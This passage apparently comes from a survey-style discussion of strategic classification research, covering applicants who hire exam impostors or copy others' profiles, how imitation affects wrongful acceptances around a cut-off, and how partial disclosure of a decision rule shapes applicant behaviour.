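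Copying a whole profile is plausible when people cannot predict their own features. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a student who doesn't know what they will score on an exam but can hire a qualified impostor to take it, which remote exams have made easier. They add that institutions can stop using features that are easy to fake, which leaves applicants with little choice but to copy someone else's whole profile.

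An impostor charges a roughly fixed fee regardless of the rise in score, which removes the limit on how far people can move. In the running example, suppose an impostor charges 0.50 and always scores above 0.6. Everyone who starts below 0.55 would hire one, those between 0.55 and 0.6 would raise their own scores for less than that, and everyone would be accepted. Xie and colleagues therefore include a chance that the institution catches impostors and rejects their clients.

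Copying can also make manipulation less successful, depending on whom people copy. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos) simulates 100 people, some of whom mix their own best response with the average behaviour of others. More imitation leads to fewer wrongful acceptances. People near the cut-off raise their scores less because some of the people they copy are too far from it to try. People far from the cut-off copy small increases that don't get them in. For example, suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and an applicant at 0.55 would have raised their score just enough to reach it. If they instead give half the weight to peers who rise by 0.01 on average, they reach only 0.58 and are rejected.

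In Barsotti and colleagues' model, people copy everyone's efforts, including those of people who did nothing, while in Lv and colleagues' model, people copy only those who were accepted. Which model is more realistic probably depends on what people can see. Successful applicants may advertise their results while others keep quiet, but friends and classmates often know about failures too.

The institution can influence this by deciding how much to disclose. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* studies people with partial knowledge of a rule and finds cases where the institution does best by revealing only part of it. For example, a technology firm might tell candidates that interviews will cover a new type of data structure, which can discourage unsuitable people from applying. The remaining candidates can also prepare for that topic instead of copying the profiles of people the firm has already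 hired.
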